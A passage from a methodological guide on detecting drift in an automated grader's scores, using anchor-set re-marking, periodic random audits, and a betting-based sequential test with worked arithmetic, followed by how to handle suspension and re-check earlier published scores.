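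| Action | When to take it |
|---|---|
| Re-mark the whole anchor set | Every month; before any planned change to the grader's version, prompt or settings; whenever the pass rate moves by more than sampling noise |
| Label about 200 random answers from the current workload | After any change in the grader; after a new version of the product; when a new subject, language or group of users appears; when the product starts to select answers or train on the grader's verdicts |
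| Suspend the score | When the anchors show a change and no fresh audit has followed; when fresh labels contradict the published score; when the corrected score is below 0% or above 100% by more than sampling error can explain; when nobody can establish which version of the grader marked the answers |

Before a planned change of grader, the evaluator should run both the old and new graders on the anchors, because the supplier may later withdraw the old one. If the verdicts differ, the anchors give only a rough first estimate of the new grader's error rates. They come from an earlier workload, so the evaluator still needs to audit the new grader on current answers.

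These triggers would miss a gradual change in the kinds of mistakes, so the company should also label about 50 random answers every week, whatever the other signals show. It can test those labels with the same kind of betting. Suppose the published score is 60%. Starting from 1, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by 1.25 for each incorrect answer and by 5/6 for each correct one. If the true score is still 60%, the average multiplier is

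0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1

and the chance that the wealth will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. If the true score has fallen to 50%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 labels on average, or three weeks. A fall to 55% is much harder to detect and would take nearly 600 labels even with the best stake. When the wealth reaches 20, the company should suspend the score and complete a full audit.

During a suspension, the company can still calculate a score from the 200 labels in the new audit alone. It can then add some of the newly labelled answers to the anchor set and record a new baseline from the current grader.

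The company should also check scores it published before the alarm, because an alarm can come hundreds of answers after the change that caused it. If the company stored those answers, it can mark them again with the newly audited grader. Otherwise it should flag every score published since the last anchor check or fresh audit that found no problem.
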